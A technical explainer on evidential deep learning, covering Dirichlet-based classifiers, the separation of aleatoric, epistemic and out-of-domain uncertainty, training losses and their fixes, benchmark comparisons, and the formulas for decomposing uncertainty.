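# Evidential deep learning: separating aleatoric, epistemic and out-of-domain uncertainty in classifiers

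## What a classifier's probabilities leave out

Evidential deep learning is a family of methods for building neural networks that classify inputs and estimate the uncertainty of each answer in the same step. An ordinary classifier outputs one set of class probabilities, whereas an evidential classifier outputs a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution. The spread of that distribution should show how much support the answer has. The name comes from *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) by Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, which drew on the theory of evidence, a generalisation of Bayesian probability that can explicitly represent "I do not know". In the same year, Malinin and Gales proposed a closely related method, the prior network, in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*. Much of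 the interest comes from uses such as medical diagnosis and driving, where a wrong answer can do serious harm and the system could hand a doubtful case to a person.

To see what the extra distribution is for, take an ordinary network that reads handwritten digits. Its last layer produces ten real numbers, the logits z₀ to z₉, and the softmax function turns them into a vector π of ten probabilities that sum to one:

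π_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average cross-entropy loss, −log π_y, where π_y is the probability the network gives to a training image's correct label, y. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. Sensoy and colleagues point out that this is maximum likelihood estimation. It produces a best guess at the probabilities but no estimate of how far off that guess might be.

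The guess has good theoretical support. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), recall the standard result that the expected loss is lowest only when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, an output of 50/50 could therefore mean only that half of all images that look like the input belong to each class. But real training sets are finite, and the network may later be given images of any kind.

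### Three reasons for a 50/50

Suppose the recogniser gives 0.5 to "1" and 0.5 to "7". The image might show a stroke with a short hook, which people write for a 1 about as often as for a 7. It might show a 7 with a crossbar, a style so rare in the training set that the network had little to learn from. Or it might be a photograph of a cat. All three could produce the same ten probabilities, but the first calls for asking the writer, the second for labelling more crossed sevens, and the third for discarding the picture and finding out how it got there.

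The uncertainty about the hooked stroke is aleatoric (also called data uncertainty). It would remain even if we knew the true class probabilities, because the classes overlap. The uncertainty about the crossed 7 is epistemic, meaning that it concerns the class probabilities themselves, and more training data should reduce it. The uncertainty about the cat is out-of-domain, because the image does not come from the distribution the classifier is meant for.

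Hüllermeier and Waegeman, in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), illustrate the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give 50/50 both times. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary would remove it, while the uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because nothing can settle the toss in advance. The paper also divides epistemic uncertainty by its cause. The learner may have estimated the best available model poorly, which more data will fix, or the chosen family of models may not contain the truth, in which case more data of the same sort will not help.

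Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a fixed description of the input. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty jointly, notes that measuring additional features can shrink it. Recording the movement of the pen as well as the finished image, for example, might separate many hooked ones from sevens. A learner also can't always tell randomness from complexity. In a 2022 lecture, *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier illustrated this with a list of numbers that begins 116, 304, 194, 341 and looks like noise. Each number is the previous one multiplied by 237, modulo 971. The whole list is predictable from this rule, but a learner that doesn't know it can at best assign probabilities to the next number.

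Authors disagree about whether the cat needs its own category of uncertainty. In the Bayesian tradition, a mismatch between training and test data counts as part of the uncertainty about the model. Malinin and Gales separated it in 2018 under the name distributional uncertainty. Their follow-up, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), used "knowledge uncertainty" for both epistemic and distributional uncertainty. Keeping the two apart is useful in practice because more labelled digits help with the crossed 7, which has a correct label among the ten, but may not help with the cat, which has none.

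A 50/50 prediction at least shows uncertainty, but cross-entropy training does not guarantee such a prediction for an input unlike the training data. Sensoy and colleagues rotated an image of a 1 in steps and fed it to LeNet, a small convolutional network trained on upright digits. The network classified the image as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, assigning quite high softmax probabilities to these wrong answers. A single probability vector therefore sometimes shows no uncertainty when it should, and it does not separate the sources of the uncertainty it does show.

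### A distribution over probability vectors

With three classes, say 1, 4 and 7, every possible probability vector is a point in a triangle. At each corner one class has probability 1, and at the centre each class has probability one third. This triangle is the simplex for three classes; the simplex for ten classes has nine dimensions. For each input, a softmax network outputs one point on the simplex, while an evidential network outputs a probability density over the whole simplex.

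The usual density is the Dirichlet distribution. For K classes it has K positive concentration parameters α₁ to α_K, and at the point π its density is

Dir(π; α) = (1 / B(α)) · Π_k π_k^(α_k − 1)

where B(α) is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. Write S for the sum of the α_k, the Dirichlet strength. The mean probability of class k is α_k / S, and the variance around that mean is m(1 − m)/(S + 1), with m for the mean. The ratios between the parameters thus fix where the distribution sits, and S fixes how narrow it is.

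The parameters can be read as counts. If we start with a flat Dirichlet, α = (1, 1, 1), and observe ten labels for one kind of image, with seven 1s, no 4s and three 7s, Bayes' rule gives another Dirichlet with α = (8, 1, 4). Each observation adds one to its class's parameter and to S. An evidential network has no such labels for a new image, so it has to output numbers to use in place of the counts.

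| Shape for three classes | α | S | Mean | Standard deviation of the first probability | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.24 | No support for any class: the cat |
| Narrow, at the centre | (100, 100, 100) | 300 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.03 | All three classes truly overlap |
| Narrow, at a corner | (100, 1, 1) | 102 | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | A clear 1 |

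The first two rows have the same mean, and a softmax network could output only that mean. The hooked stroke could be a 1 or a 7, so it should give a narrow peak halfway along the edge between those two classes, for instance α = (100, 1, 100). Ideally, the crossed 7 would give a broad hump leaning towards the 7 corner. With α = (1, 1, 8), the mean probability of a 7 is 0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.12.

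An ordinary network's output can be read as the mean of a Dirichlet. If α_k = exp(z_k), the softmax output is exactly that mean, α_k / S. But adding 2 to every logit multiplies every α_k, and therefore S, by about 7.4 without changing the softmax output or the loss. As Malinin and Gales observe, standard cross-entropy training therefore leaves S, which controls the Dirichlet's width, undetermined. Getting a meaningful width takes a different loss function, and even then the ideal shapes in the table are not guaranteed. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, in their survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), warn that ordinary training on labelled examples does not push a Dirichlet network to produce them.

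### Many networks or one

An older way to get a spread of predictions is to use many networks. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting, and Bayes' rule concentrates that distribution on the settings that fit the training data. The exact calculation is infeasible for all but small networks, so practitioners sample several weight settings and average their predictions. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this by running one network repeatedly with random units switched off, while an ensemble trains several separate networks. Each member's prediction is a point on the simplex. If five members all predict 50/50 for an image, their agreement indicates that the image is ambiguous. If some predict 95/5 and the others 5/95, the average may still be near 50/50, but the scatter shows that the training data did not determine the prediction.

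Both methods need extra computation at every prediction, and an ensemble also needs it in training. The result is only as good as the variety among the members. Malinin and Gales add that, for large networks, nobody can guarantee that the members will disagree far from the training data, where they should. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) drew attention to "epistemic collapse", in which measured epistemic uncertainty vanishes as networks grow.

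An evidential network predicts the spread directly, with one set of weights and one forward pass. Ulmer and colleagues trained an ensemble of 50 networks, a dropout network with 50 passes per prediction and one evidential network on the Iris data, which contains measurements of three species of flower. They then tested each at a point far from any training example. The ensemble and the dropout network still favoured two of the species, while the evidential network produced an almost flat density. The comparison covers only three test points on a toy problem, so it is just an illustration. The evidential approach also has a drawback in principle, because one fixed set of weights cannot express uncertainty about the weights. The network must instead learn from single labels how wide its distribution should be.

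### Yardsticks

Claims that one method handles uncertainty better than another are mostly based on four measures. One is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the average cross-entropy loss on the test data. If a classifier gives the correct labels of three digits probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the NLL is their average, 1.03. Lower is better. A single confident mistake can raise the NLL a lot, because a probability of 0.001 for the correct label gives a loss of 6.9. When classes overlap, even a classifier that outputs the true probabilities has an NLL above zero.

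A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. Of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. For example, one bin might hold 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 54 are correct, and another might hold 40 with an average confidence of 0.60, of which 20 are correct. The accuracies are 0.90 and 0.50, so the gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

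Guo and colleagues made this measure popular by showing that a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, was far more confident than it was accurate, whereas a five-layer LeNet was well calibrated. But *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which newer architectures, including Vision Transformers, combined high accuracy with good calibration. A classifier can also have a low ECE and still be useless. For example, one that gives every digit a probability of 0.1, whatever the image, has an ECE of zero on a test set with equal numbers of each digit.

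The usual measure of how well an uncertainty score separates foreign inputs from familiar ones is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen foreign input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar digits score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two foreign cat images score 0.5 and 0.9. The cat scores higher in five of the six cat-digit pairs, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% by chance. Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, a high value doesn't provide a cut-off to use in practice. The result also holds only for the foreign images the tester picked.

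Rejection requires a threshold, and the system declines to answer whenever uncertainty exceeds it. For example, a classifier might label 90 of 100 images correctly. If it rejects the 20 most uncertain images, and these include 8 of the 10 errors, it gets 78 of the remaining 80 right. Accuracy rises from 90% to 97.5%, while coverage, the share of images answered, falls to 80%. Rejecting 20 images at random would leave the expected accuracy at 90%. Varying the threshold gives a curve of accuracy against coverage, and the area under it summarises each method in a single number.

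In the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, which would catch the hooked stroke, from novelty rejection, which would catch the cat. A standard classifier learns how labels depend on inputs but little about which inputs are common, so they argue that it can support ambiguity rejection but not novelty rejection. The same objection applies to an evidential network, which is also a classifier trained on labels, unless its training includes information about what familiar inputs look like.

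Recent results partly support the objection. Hofman, Damke and colleagues built the software package *probly* (2026) to compare uncertainty methods under common protocols, and tested the methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The method of Sensoy and colleagues and a second evidential method were consistently worse than a single ordinary network at rejecting uncertain predictions. Both were again among the worst on images far from the training domain.

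None of these measures captures class overlap itself, because a test image normally has only one label, which cannot show that two classes are equally likely. Some data sets, though still a minority, record several annotators' votes for each image, and Hofman and colleagues treat the share of votes for each class as a reasonable stand-in for the true class probabilities.

### Two meanings of "total"

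Most of this literature defines total uncertainty as the entropy of the mean class probabilities, −Σ_k m_k log m_k. For a mean of 50/50 the entropy is 0.69, whether the cause is a hooked stroke, a crossed 7 or a cat. It is 1.10 for both the flat Dirichlet in the table and the one with a narrow peak at the centre. Separating the kinds of uncertainty means splitting this entropy into parts, which requires the spread of the distribution as well as its mean.

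Kandemir, Haussmann and colleagues use "calibration" differently in *Evidential Turing Processes* (2021). Their "total calibration" requires a single model to quantify how badly it fits the data, how much the classes overlap and whether an input belongs to the domain. They measure these three abilities with NLL, ECE and AUROC respectively, and concede that the last two are indirect substitutes for quantities that nobody can compute from a test set. A classifier can report an accurate total uncertainty for every digit and still fail this requirement, for instance by giving the hooked stroke and the cat the same score.

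## How an evidential classifier is built and trained

Sensoy and colleagues changed only the output layer and the loss function of an ordinary classifier. The output layer now produces the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and the new loss function trains the network to produce suitable values for them.

### Belief masses and subjective logic

In the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, a reasoner can distribute one unit of belief over sets of answers as well as single answers. Someone looking at the hooked stroke could put most of the belief on the set {1, 7} without dividing it between the two digits. Belief placed on the full set of ten digits represents ignorance, because it favours none of them.

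Subjective logic, a formalism by Audun Jøsang, ties such opinions to probability distributions. Its general form also allows belief in sets like {1, 7}, as Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, but evidential networks normally use a restricted form. It has a belief mass b_k for each of the K classes and a single uncertainty mass u for the full set, and these K + 1 numbers sum to one. Both kinds of mass come from the evidence e_k, a non-negative number for each class:

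b_k = e_k / S,  u = K / S,  S = Σ_k (e_k + 1)

The corresponding Dirichlet distribution has parameters α_k = e_k + 1, so S is its strength and u is its vacuity. With no evidence for any class, S equals K, the vacuity is 1 and the Dirichlet is flat.

Sensoy and colleagues give an example with ten classes. One class has a belief of 0.8 and the other nine have zero, which leaves an uncertainty mass of u = 0.2. Then S = 10 / 0.2 = 50, and the evidence for the favoured class is 0.8 × 50 = 40. The Dirichlet is (41, 1, …, 1), so the mean probability of the favoured class is 41/50 = 0.82. That is 0.02 more than the belief, because each class also receives a tenth of the uncertainty mass.

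The formula α = e + 1 depends on two conventions. The base rate determines how the classes share the uncertainty mass, here equally. The prior weight W determines how much evidence is needed to outweigh the base rate. Subjective logic allows other values of W, but Sensoy and colleagues set it to K, the number of classes, which adds 1 to the evidence for each class.

A network can output evidence if ReLU replaces its softmax function. ReLU keeps positive logits and turns negative ones into zero, so an image that produces ten negative logits has no evidence for any digit. This later turned out to cause trouble in training, although zero evidence seems to be the right output for an image that isn't a digit, such as a cat.

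### Three candidate losses

Sensoy and colleagues derived three losses that measure how well a Dirichlet fits a single label. The first, known as type II maximum likelihood, averages the probability of the true class over the Dirichlet and then takes the negative logarithm. This equals the cross-entropy of the mean probabilities. The other two compute a loss at each point π of the simplex and then average it over the Dirichlet. One uses the cross-entropy and the other uses the squared error Σ_k (y_k − π_k)², where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. All three have exact formulas, so training requires no sampling from the Dirichlet.

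The table applies them to the ten-class example and to a flat Dirichlet. In the formulas, m_k is the mean α_k / S, α_y is the true class's parameter, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers.

| Loss | Formula | Confident and right | No evidence | Confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood | log S − log α_y | 0.20 | 2.30 | 3.91 |
| Expected cross-entropy | ψ(S) − ψ(α_y) | 0.20 | 2.83 | 4.48 |
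| Expected squared error | Σ_k (y_k − m_k)² + Σ_k m_k(1 − m_k)/(S + 1) | 0.042 | 0.98 | 1.64 |

Each loss penalizes a prediction made without evidence less than a confident wrong prediction and more than a confident correct one. Sensoy and colleagues chose the squared error because, in their trials, the two logarithmic losses produced excessively high belief masses and trained less stably. They left the theoretical explanation to future work.

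The squared-error formula adds an error term for the mean and a variance term for the Dirichlet. If the favoured class in the example is the true one, the error term is 0.18² + 9 × 0.02² = 0.036 and the variance term is 0.324/51 = 0.006, for a total of 0.042. If one of the other nine classes is true, the error term rises to 0.82² + 0.98² + 8 × 0.02² = 1.636. The variance term stays at 0.006 because it does not depend on the label.

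Sensoy and colleagues proved three propositions about this loss. The variance part is smaller than the error part for every class, so fitting the label takes priority over narrowing the distribution. The error part falls whenever the true class gains evidence, and also when the wrong class with the most evidence loses some. The third proposition doesn't extend to every wrong class. With three classes and α = (1, 50, 5), where the first class is true, the error part is 1.77. Removing the third class's evidence raises it to 1.89, because most of the freed probability goes to the second class, which is also wrong. The second and third propositions cover only the error part, and all three concern a single labelled image, so they don't establish that the network will produce little evidence for an unfamiliar image.

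### The penalty on misleading evidence

Suppose the network learns that a large loop is evidence for a 0. Some 6s have a large loop too, and they will also receive evidence for a 0. If such 6s are rare, weakening the pattern may cost more on the 0s than it saves on the 6s, so the misleading evidence stays. Sensoy and colleagues wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero for an image that the network cannot classify correctly. They therefore added a penalty:

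λ_t · KL[ Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The vector α̃ is a copy of α with the true class's parameter reset to 1, so the penalty pulls only the evidence for wrong classes towards zero. In the ten-class example, if the favoured class is the true one, every entry of α̃ is 1 and the penalty is zero. If another class is true, α̃ is still (41, 1, …, 1) and the divergence is 13.4, about eight times the squared-error loss of 1.64.

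Such a heavy penalty would be harmful at the start of training, when the network gets most images wrong and could lower its loss quickly by producing little evidence for any class on every image. The weight λ_t therefore rises by 0.1 with each epoch (one pass through the training data) and reaches 1 at the tenth. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the 2018 method reached 88.5% accuracy with the rising weight and 75.0% with a weight of 1 throughout.

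### The experiments of 2018

Sensoy and colleagues compared their evidential network with an ordinary softmax network, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble and three Bayesian neural networks, all built on LeNet. They trained one set of models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and another on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The evidential network was 99.3% accurate on MNIST, where the others scored between 99.1% and 99.5%, and 83% accurate on the CIFAR-10 classes, where the others scored between 76% and 84%. These figures count a prediction with a vacuity of 1 as an error, although it amounts to declining to answer. When the network rejected the digits with the highest vacuity, its accuracy on the rest rose towards 100%.

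The out-of-domain test used notMNIST letters for the digit models and the five classes left out of training for the CIFAR models. Some later methods require out-of-domain images during training, but none of these models used them. Every prediction would be wrong, so the ideal output was a uniform mean, which has the highest possible entropy (2.30 for ten classes and 1.61 for five). The evidential network came closest to this maximum in both tests, but the paper shows the result only as curves and gives no detection score.

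In the rotation test, where the softmax network had gone wrong, the evidential network's class probabilities dropped sharply after about 50 degrees and its uncertainty rose. The last test used adversarial images made with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's loss. Dropout was the most accurate on the altered digits but was confident in its wrong answers, while the evidential network was highly uncertain about its wrong answers. The ensemble was excluded from this test because its training had included adversarial images.

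Sensoy and colleagues concluded that their 2018 method beat the best Bayesian networks "by a large margin". Chen and colleagues later found a smaller advantage when they trained several methods on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, a larger convolutional network, and tested them on six foreign image sets. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Like the AUROC, it depends only on how well the score ranks familiar images against foreign ones, but its chance level varies with the mix of images. The average AUPR was 79.8% for dropout, 82.3% for the 2018 method and 84.5% for an ensemble of five networks.

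### Images that stop teaching the network

A more basic problem was the method's low accuracy on harder data. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, traced this to images for which the network outputs no evidence. They proved that such images have no effect on the weights, whatever their labels.

The proof applies the chain rule at the output layer. The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit z_k is the derivative of the loss with respect to α_k times the derivative of the evidence with respect to z_k. ReLU is constant at zero for negative logits, so the second factor is exactly zero there. If all the logits are negative, none of them receives a gradient, whatever the label. In a softmax network, by contrast, the gradient for the true class is π_y − 1, which is largest in magnitude when the network gives the correct answer almost no probability.

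Softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), and the exponential, exp(z), can also turn logits into evidence. Neither reaches zero, so every image keeps some influence on training, though this influence shrinks with the evidence. Pandey and Yu recommend the exponential because its gradient is larger, but by their own formulas it is only 1 + exp(z) times the softplus gradient, a factor that is at most two for negative logits and approaches one as the evidence vanishes. The exponential has a clearer advantage when the network assigns a lot of evidence to a wrong class. Under the marginal-likelihood loss, the gradient that corrects this error nearly disappears with ReLU or softplus, but approaches the ordinary softmax gradient with the exponential.

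The KL penalty can't help the network learn from an image that has no evidence for any class, because the penalty excludes evidence for the true class. It can even put more images in this state by removing their evidence for wrong classes.

Pandey and Yu showed the failure by training LeNet, without its dropout layer, on four digits. They used ReLU, the squared-error loss and no KL penalty. An ordinary softmax network quickly learned all four digits. The evidential network learned two. Its evidence for the other two fell to zero within a few iterations, and its accuracy was still 50% after 100 iterations.

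Their remedy is an extra loss term, −u · log e_y, where e_y is the evidence for the true class and the vacuity u is treated as a constant during training. With exponential evidence, this term pushes up the true class's logit with a gradient of size u, which is largest when the network has no evidence and shrinks as evidence accumulates. The table gives their accuracies on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in per cent, with the extra term added to the exponential version.

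| Loss | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Exponential with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 31.5 | 15.7 | 43.0 | 75.7 |
| Expected cross-entropy | 68.6 | 74.4 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| Marginal likelihood | 61.3 | 74.5 | 76.1 | 76.4 |

The squared error, which Sensoy and colleagues had preferred on simpler data, performed worst in every column. Pandey and Yu blame its limited range, since it can never exceed 2 however wrong the network is. The remedy improved its results substantially, but improved those of the logarithmic losses by only 0.1 to 0.3 points once exponential evidence was in place.

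They also counted how many of the 50,000 training images had an average of at most 0.01 units of evidence per class, which corresponds to a vacuity of at least 0.99. With the marginal-likelihood loss and a full-strength KL penalty, the count was 50,000 for ReLU, 48,318 for the exponential, 29,483 for softplus and only 30 with the remedy. The remedy works as intended. But the exponential left more images with almost no evidence than softplus did, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the exponential has the smallest zero-evidence region.

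The effect on out-of-domain detection was modest. When Pandey and Yu tested the CIFAR-100 models on photographs of house numbers, the AUROC was 74.3% with ReLU, 80.6% with softplus, 88.0% with the exponential and 88.3% with the remedy. An ordinary softmax network scored 86.7% using its highest class probability. The ReLU and softplus versions did worse than this network, and the best evidential version beat it by less than two points on this one out-of-domain dataset.

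*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) extended the remedy to other output functions and introduced one that is exponential for negative logits and linear for positive ones, so that evidence does not grow exponentially. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-100 came from replacing ReLU. Averaged over three runs, accuracy was 55.5% with ReLU and between 75.5% and 75.8% with the other three functions, and the remedy added another 0.2 to 0.5 points.

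The remedy made a much bigger difference under a strong KL penalty. With the full weight of 1, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 34.3% without the remedy and stayed at about 70% with it. However, the ECE was worse with the remedy, at 26.4% compared with 1.6%. The network trained without it gave nearly uniform probabilities to many images, and its low confidence matched its low accuracy. The network trained with the remedy was right far more often than its confidence suggested.

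Pandey and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-100 model with adversarial images and found that, without the penalty, its vacuity stayed low even as stronger attacks caused more errors. A heavier penalty raised vacuity but reduced accuracy.

### Relaxing the original settings

In *R-EDL*, Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) questioned whether the 2018 design needs the fixed prior weight and the variance part of the loss. Their later method, Re-EDL, also drops the KL penalty, and subjective logic does not require any of these three components.

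When there are many classes, setting the prior weight W equal to the number of classes K can keep a class's probability low even when all the evidence supports it. Suppose a network with 100 classes has 100 units of evidence for one class and none for the others. The mean probability for that class is only (100 + 1)/(100 + 100), or about 0.5. Chen and colleagues replace the 1 in α = e + 1 with an adjustable constant W/K and choose its value on held-out data. With a constant of 0.1, the same evidence gives a probability of 0.91. With a constant of zero, the probabilities would depend only on the proportions of the evidence, not its amount. The best value varies with the task and the loss, and nobody has a rule for predicting it. For CIFAR-10, it was 0.1 in R-EDL and 0.8 in Re-EDL.

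They object to the variance part because it reaches its minimum only when the Dirichlet shrinks to a single point, which takes unlimited evidence and encourages overconfidence. Both new methods therefore keep only the error part, Σ_k (y_k − m_k)². But removing the variance part does not remove the incentive to accumulate evidence, because the error part also falls with every unit of evidence added to the true class, by the second proposition of Sensoy and colleagues.

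The objection to the KL penalty is that it acts on the evidence for wrong classes in every training image, although it was intended only to reduce the evidence for images that the network cannot classify. A badly written 3 may look somewhat like an 8, so some evidence for an 8 would be reasonable. On CIFAR-10 test images, the 2018 method assigned an average of 283 units of evidence to the true class and 1.7 to all the others combined. Without the penalty, the averages were 1,123 and 49.

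Chen and colleagues removed the three settings individually and in combination. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 and mean AUPR over the six foreign sets, both as percentages averaged over five runs.

| Settings removed | Accuracy | Out-of-domain AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| None (the 2018 method) | 88.5 | 82.3 |
| Fixed prior weight | 89.3 | 83.8 |
| Variance part | 88.3 | 82.4 |
| KL penalty | 90.2 | 84.5 |
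| Prior weight and variance part (R-EDL) | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| Prior weight and KL penalty | 90.3 | 84.5 |
| Variance part and KL penalty | 90.2 | 85.1 |
| All three (Re-EDL) | 90.1 | 85.5 |

Removing only the KL penalty accounts for 2.2 of the 3.1 points gained in AUPR, while removing only the variance part makes almost no difference. The standard deviation between runs is 0.8 to 1.8 points, so the order of the last few rows in the table is uncertain. The gain also depends on how well the original method is trained. The R-EDL paper reported an improvement of 5.9 points in detecting house numbers, but its version of the 2018 method had an accuracy of only 83.6%. When the same researchers retrained that method for the later paper, its accuracy was 88.5% and the improvement shrank to 2.7 points.

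These results may be compatible with the finding that a network without the KL penalty stays confident under attack, despite the apparent contradiction. The AUPR depends only on ranking, so a network can separate foreign images from familiar ones while assigning a tiny vacuity to both. Without the penalty, the average foreign image received 471 units of evidence, or a vacuity of about 0.02. With it, the average was 29 units, or a vacuity of about 0.26. Anyone who wants to read vacuity as a direct measure of ignorance has reason to keep the penalty, even if the ranking is slightly worse.

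The penalty also helped when Chen and colleagues added strong random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. R-EDL, which keeps the penalty, separated noisy images from clean ones with an AUPR of 93.5%, compared with 89.8% for Re-EDL. They suggest that the penalty limits overfitting by keeping the outputs small. In tests with only a few training images per class, neither method was consistently better.

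But the penalty can also make the Dirichlet redundant. If nearly all the evidence belongs to one class, the amount of that evidence largely determines both the highest mean probability and the vacuity, so the two rank images in almost the same order. In the 2018 method, the AUPR for detecting house numbers was 82.30% using the highest probability and 82.32% using the vacuity. In Re-EDL, the vacuity did better, with 89.9% against 87.8% for the highest probability.

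Researchers still disagree about which output function to use. Re-EDL worked best with softplus, averaging an AUPR of 85.5%, compared with 82.4% for the exponential and 81.8% for ReLU. Pandey and Yu had found the exponential best, though with a different loss and data set. Both groups advise against ReLU, which the original design used.

With all three settings removed, Re-EDL trains the mean probabilities directly towards the labels, and the width of the Dirichlet no longer appears in the loss. It differs from an ordinary classifier in how it turns logits into probabilities. It applies softplus instead of the exponential and adds a constant to every class before normalising. Chen and colleagues consider this conversion the essential part of evidential learning. A softmax network trained with the same squared error had an AUPR of 81.3%. Adding only the constant raised it to 82.4%, switching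 only to softplus raised it to 83.5%, and the two together gave Re-EDL's 85.5%.

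## Measuring each kind of uncertainty from a Dirichlet distribution

A trained evidential network outputs K concentration parameters α_k for each image. Researchers have proposed several formulas for computing a score for each kind of uncertainty from these parameters. All of them use only the mean probabilities m_k = α_k / S and the Dirichlet strength S.

The table gives each formula and its value for two images shown to a recogniser with two classes, 1 and 7. The Dirichlet distribution has a mean of 50/50 for both images. For the first, the network has no evidence and outputs the flat Dir(1, 1). For the second, it outputs Dir(50, 50), which has a narrow peak in the middle, as it should for a hooked stroke. The symbols ψ and B(α) have the same meaning as before. Entropies are in nats (using natural logarithms), and the two variance rows are for a single class.

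| Measure | Formula | Dir(1, 1) | Dir(50, 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the mean (total) | −Σ_k m_k log m_k | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Σ_k m_k [ψ(S + 1) − ψ(α_k + 1)] | 0.500 | 0.688 |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | total minus expected entropy | 0.193 | 0.005 |
| Vacuity (epistemic) | K / S | 1 | 0.02 |
| Differential entropy (epistemic) | log B(α) + (S − K) ψ(S) − Σ_k (α_k − 1) ψ(α_k) | 0 | −1.58 |
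| Var[π_k] (epistemic) | m_k (1 − m_k) / (S + 1) | 0.083 | 0.002 |
| E[π_k(1 − π_k)] (aleatoric) | m_k (1 − m_k) S / (S + 1) | 0.167 | 0.248 |

The first row depends only on the mean, so it can't tell the images apart. Every other row can, because S enters its formula.

### Splitting the entropy

The entropy of the true class probabilities π would measure the aleatoric uncertainty, but π is unknown, so the expected entropy is used instead, which averages the entropy over the Dirichlet. Subtracting the expected entropy from the total uncertainty gives the mutual information between the label and π, which measures how much one label for this image would reduce uncertainty about π on average. The mutual information is zero when the Dirichlet shrinks to a single point, because there is then no uncertainty about π left to reduce.

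When the Dirichlet parameters are whole numbers, the differences between digamma terms reduce to sums of fractions. For Dir(1, 1), ψ(3) − ψ(2) = 1/2, so the expected entropy is 0.500 and the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193. For Dir(50, 50), ψ(101) − ψ(51) = 1/51 + 1/52 + … + 1/100 = 0.688, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.688 = 0.005. Mutual information is much higher for the image without evidence, as intended.

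The expected entropy rises from 0.500 to 0.688 even though the mean is the same. Under the flat Dirichlet, π could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and every value other than 0.5 has a lower entropy than a 50/50 split. As S grows around a fixed mean, the expected entropy rises towards the entropy of that mean. The aleatoric score therefore depends on the amount of evidence as well as on class overlap, and more training data can raise it.

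The share of a flat Dirichlet's uncertainty that the formula labels aleatoric grows with the number of classes. Over ten digits, a flat Dirichlet has a total entropy of 2.30, made up of 1.93 expected entropy and 0.37 mutual information, so 84% of the uncertainty is labeled aleatoric although the network has no evidence. With 1,000 classes the share is 94%. A hooked stroke with α = 100 for both the 1 and the 7, and α = 1 for each of the other eight digits, has an expected entropy of 0.89, less than half that of a cat image with a flat Dirichlet. Using expected entropy to decide which images to send back to the writer would therefore put the cat first. Mutual information orders the two correctly, at 0.37 for the cat and 0.02 for the stroke.

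### Vacuity, differential entropy and variance

Vacuity depends only on S, not on the mean. Differential entropy measures how spread out the density is over the simplex. It is highest for the flat Dirichlet and falls without limit as the density narrows. Unlike ordinary entropy, it can be negative, and with ten classes even the flat Dirichlet has a value of −12.8. It can therefore be used to rank images, but its value can't be read as an amount of ignorance. *Think Twice Before Selection* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) multiplies it by the expected entropy to choose which medical images to label. Differential entropy needs rescaling before it is used in such a product, because when it is negative, more class overlap raises the expected entropy but lowers the score.

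The variance split treats one class at a time. Let the label be 1 if the image belongs to class k and 0 if it doesn't. The label's variance, m_k(1 − m_k), is the sum of Var[π_k] and E[π_k(1 − π_k)]. The first term is epistemic, the uncertainty about the probability π_k. The second is aleatoric, the randomness that would remain if π_k were known. A third term appears when the network's weights are random too. For a Dirichlet, the epistemic share of the variance is 1/(S + 1), whatever the mean. A network with no evidence for any of ten digits has S = 10, so only about 9% of the variance counts as epistemic.

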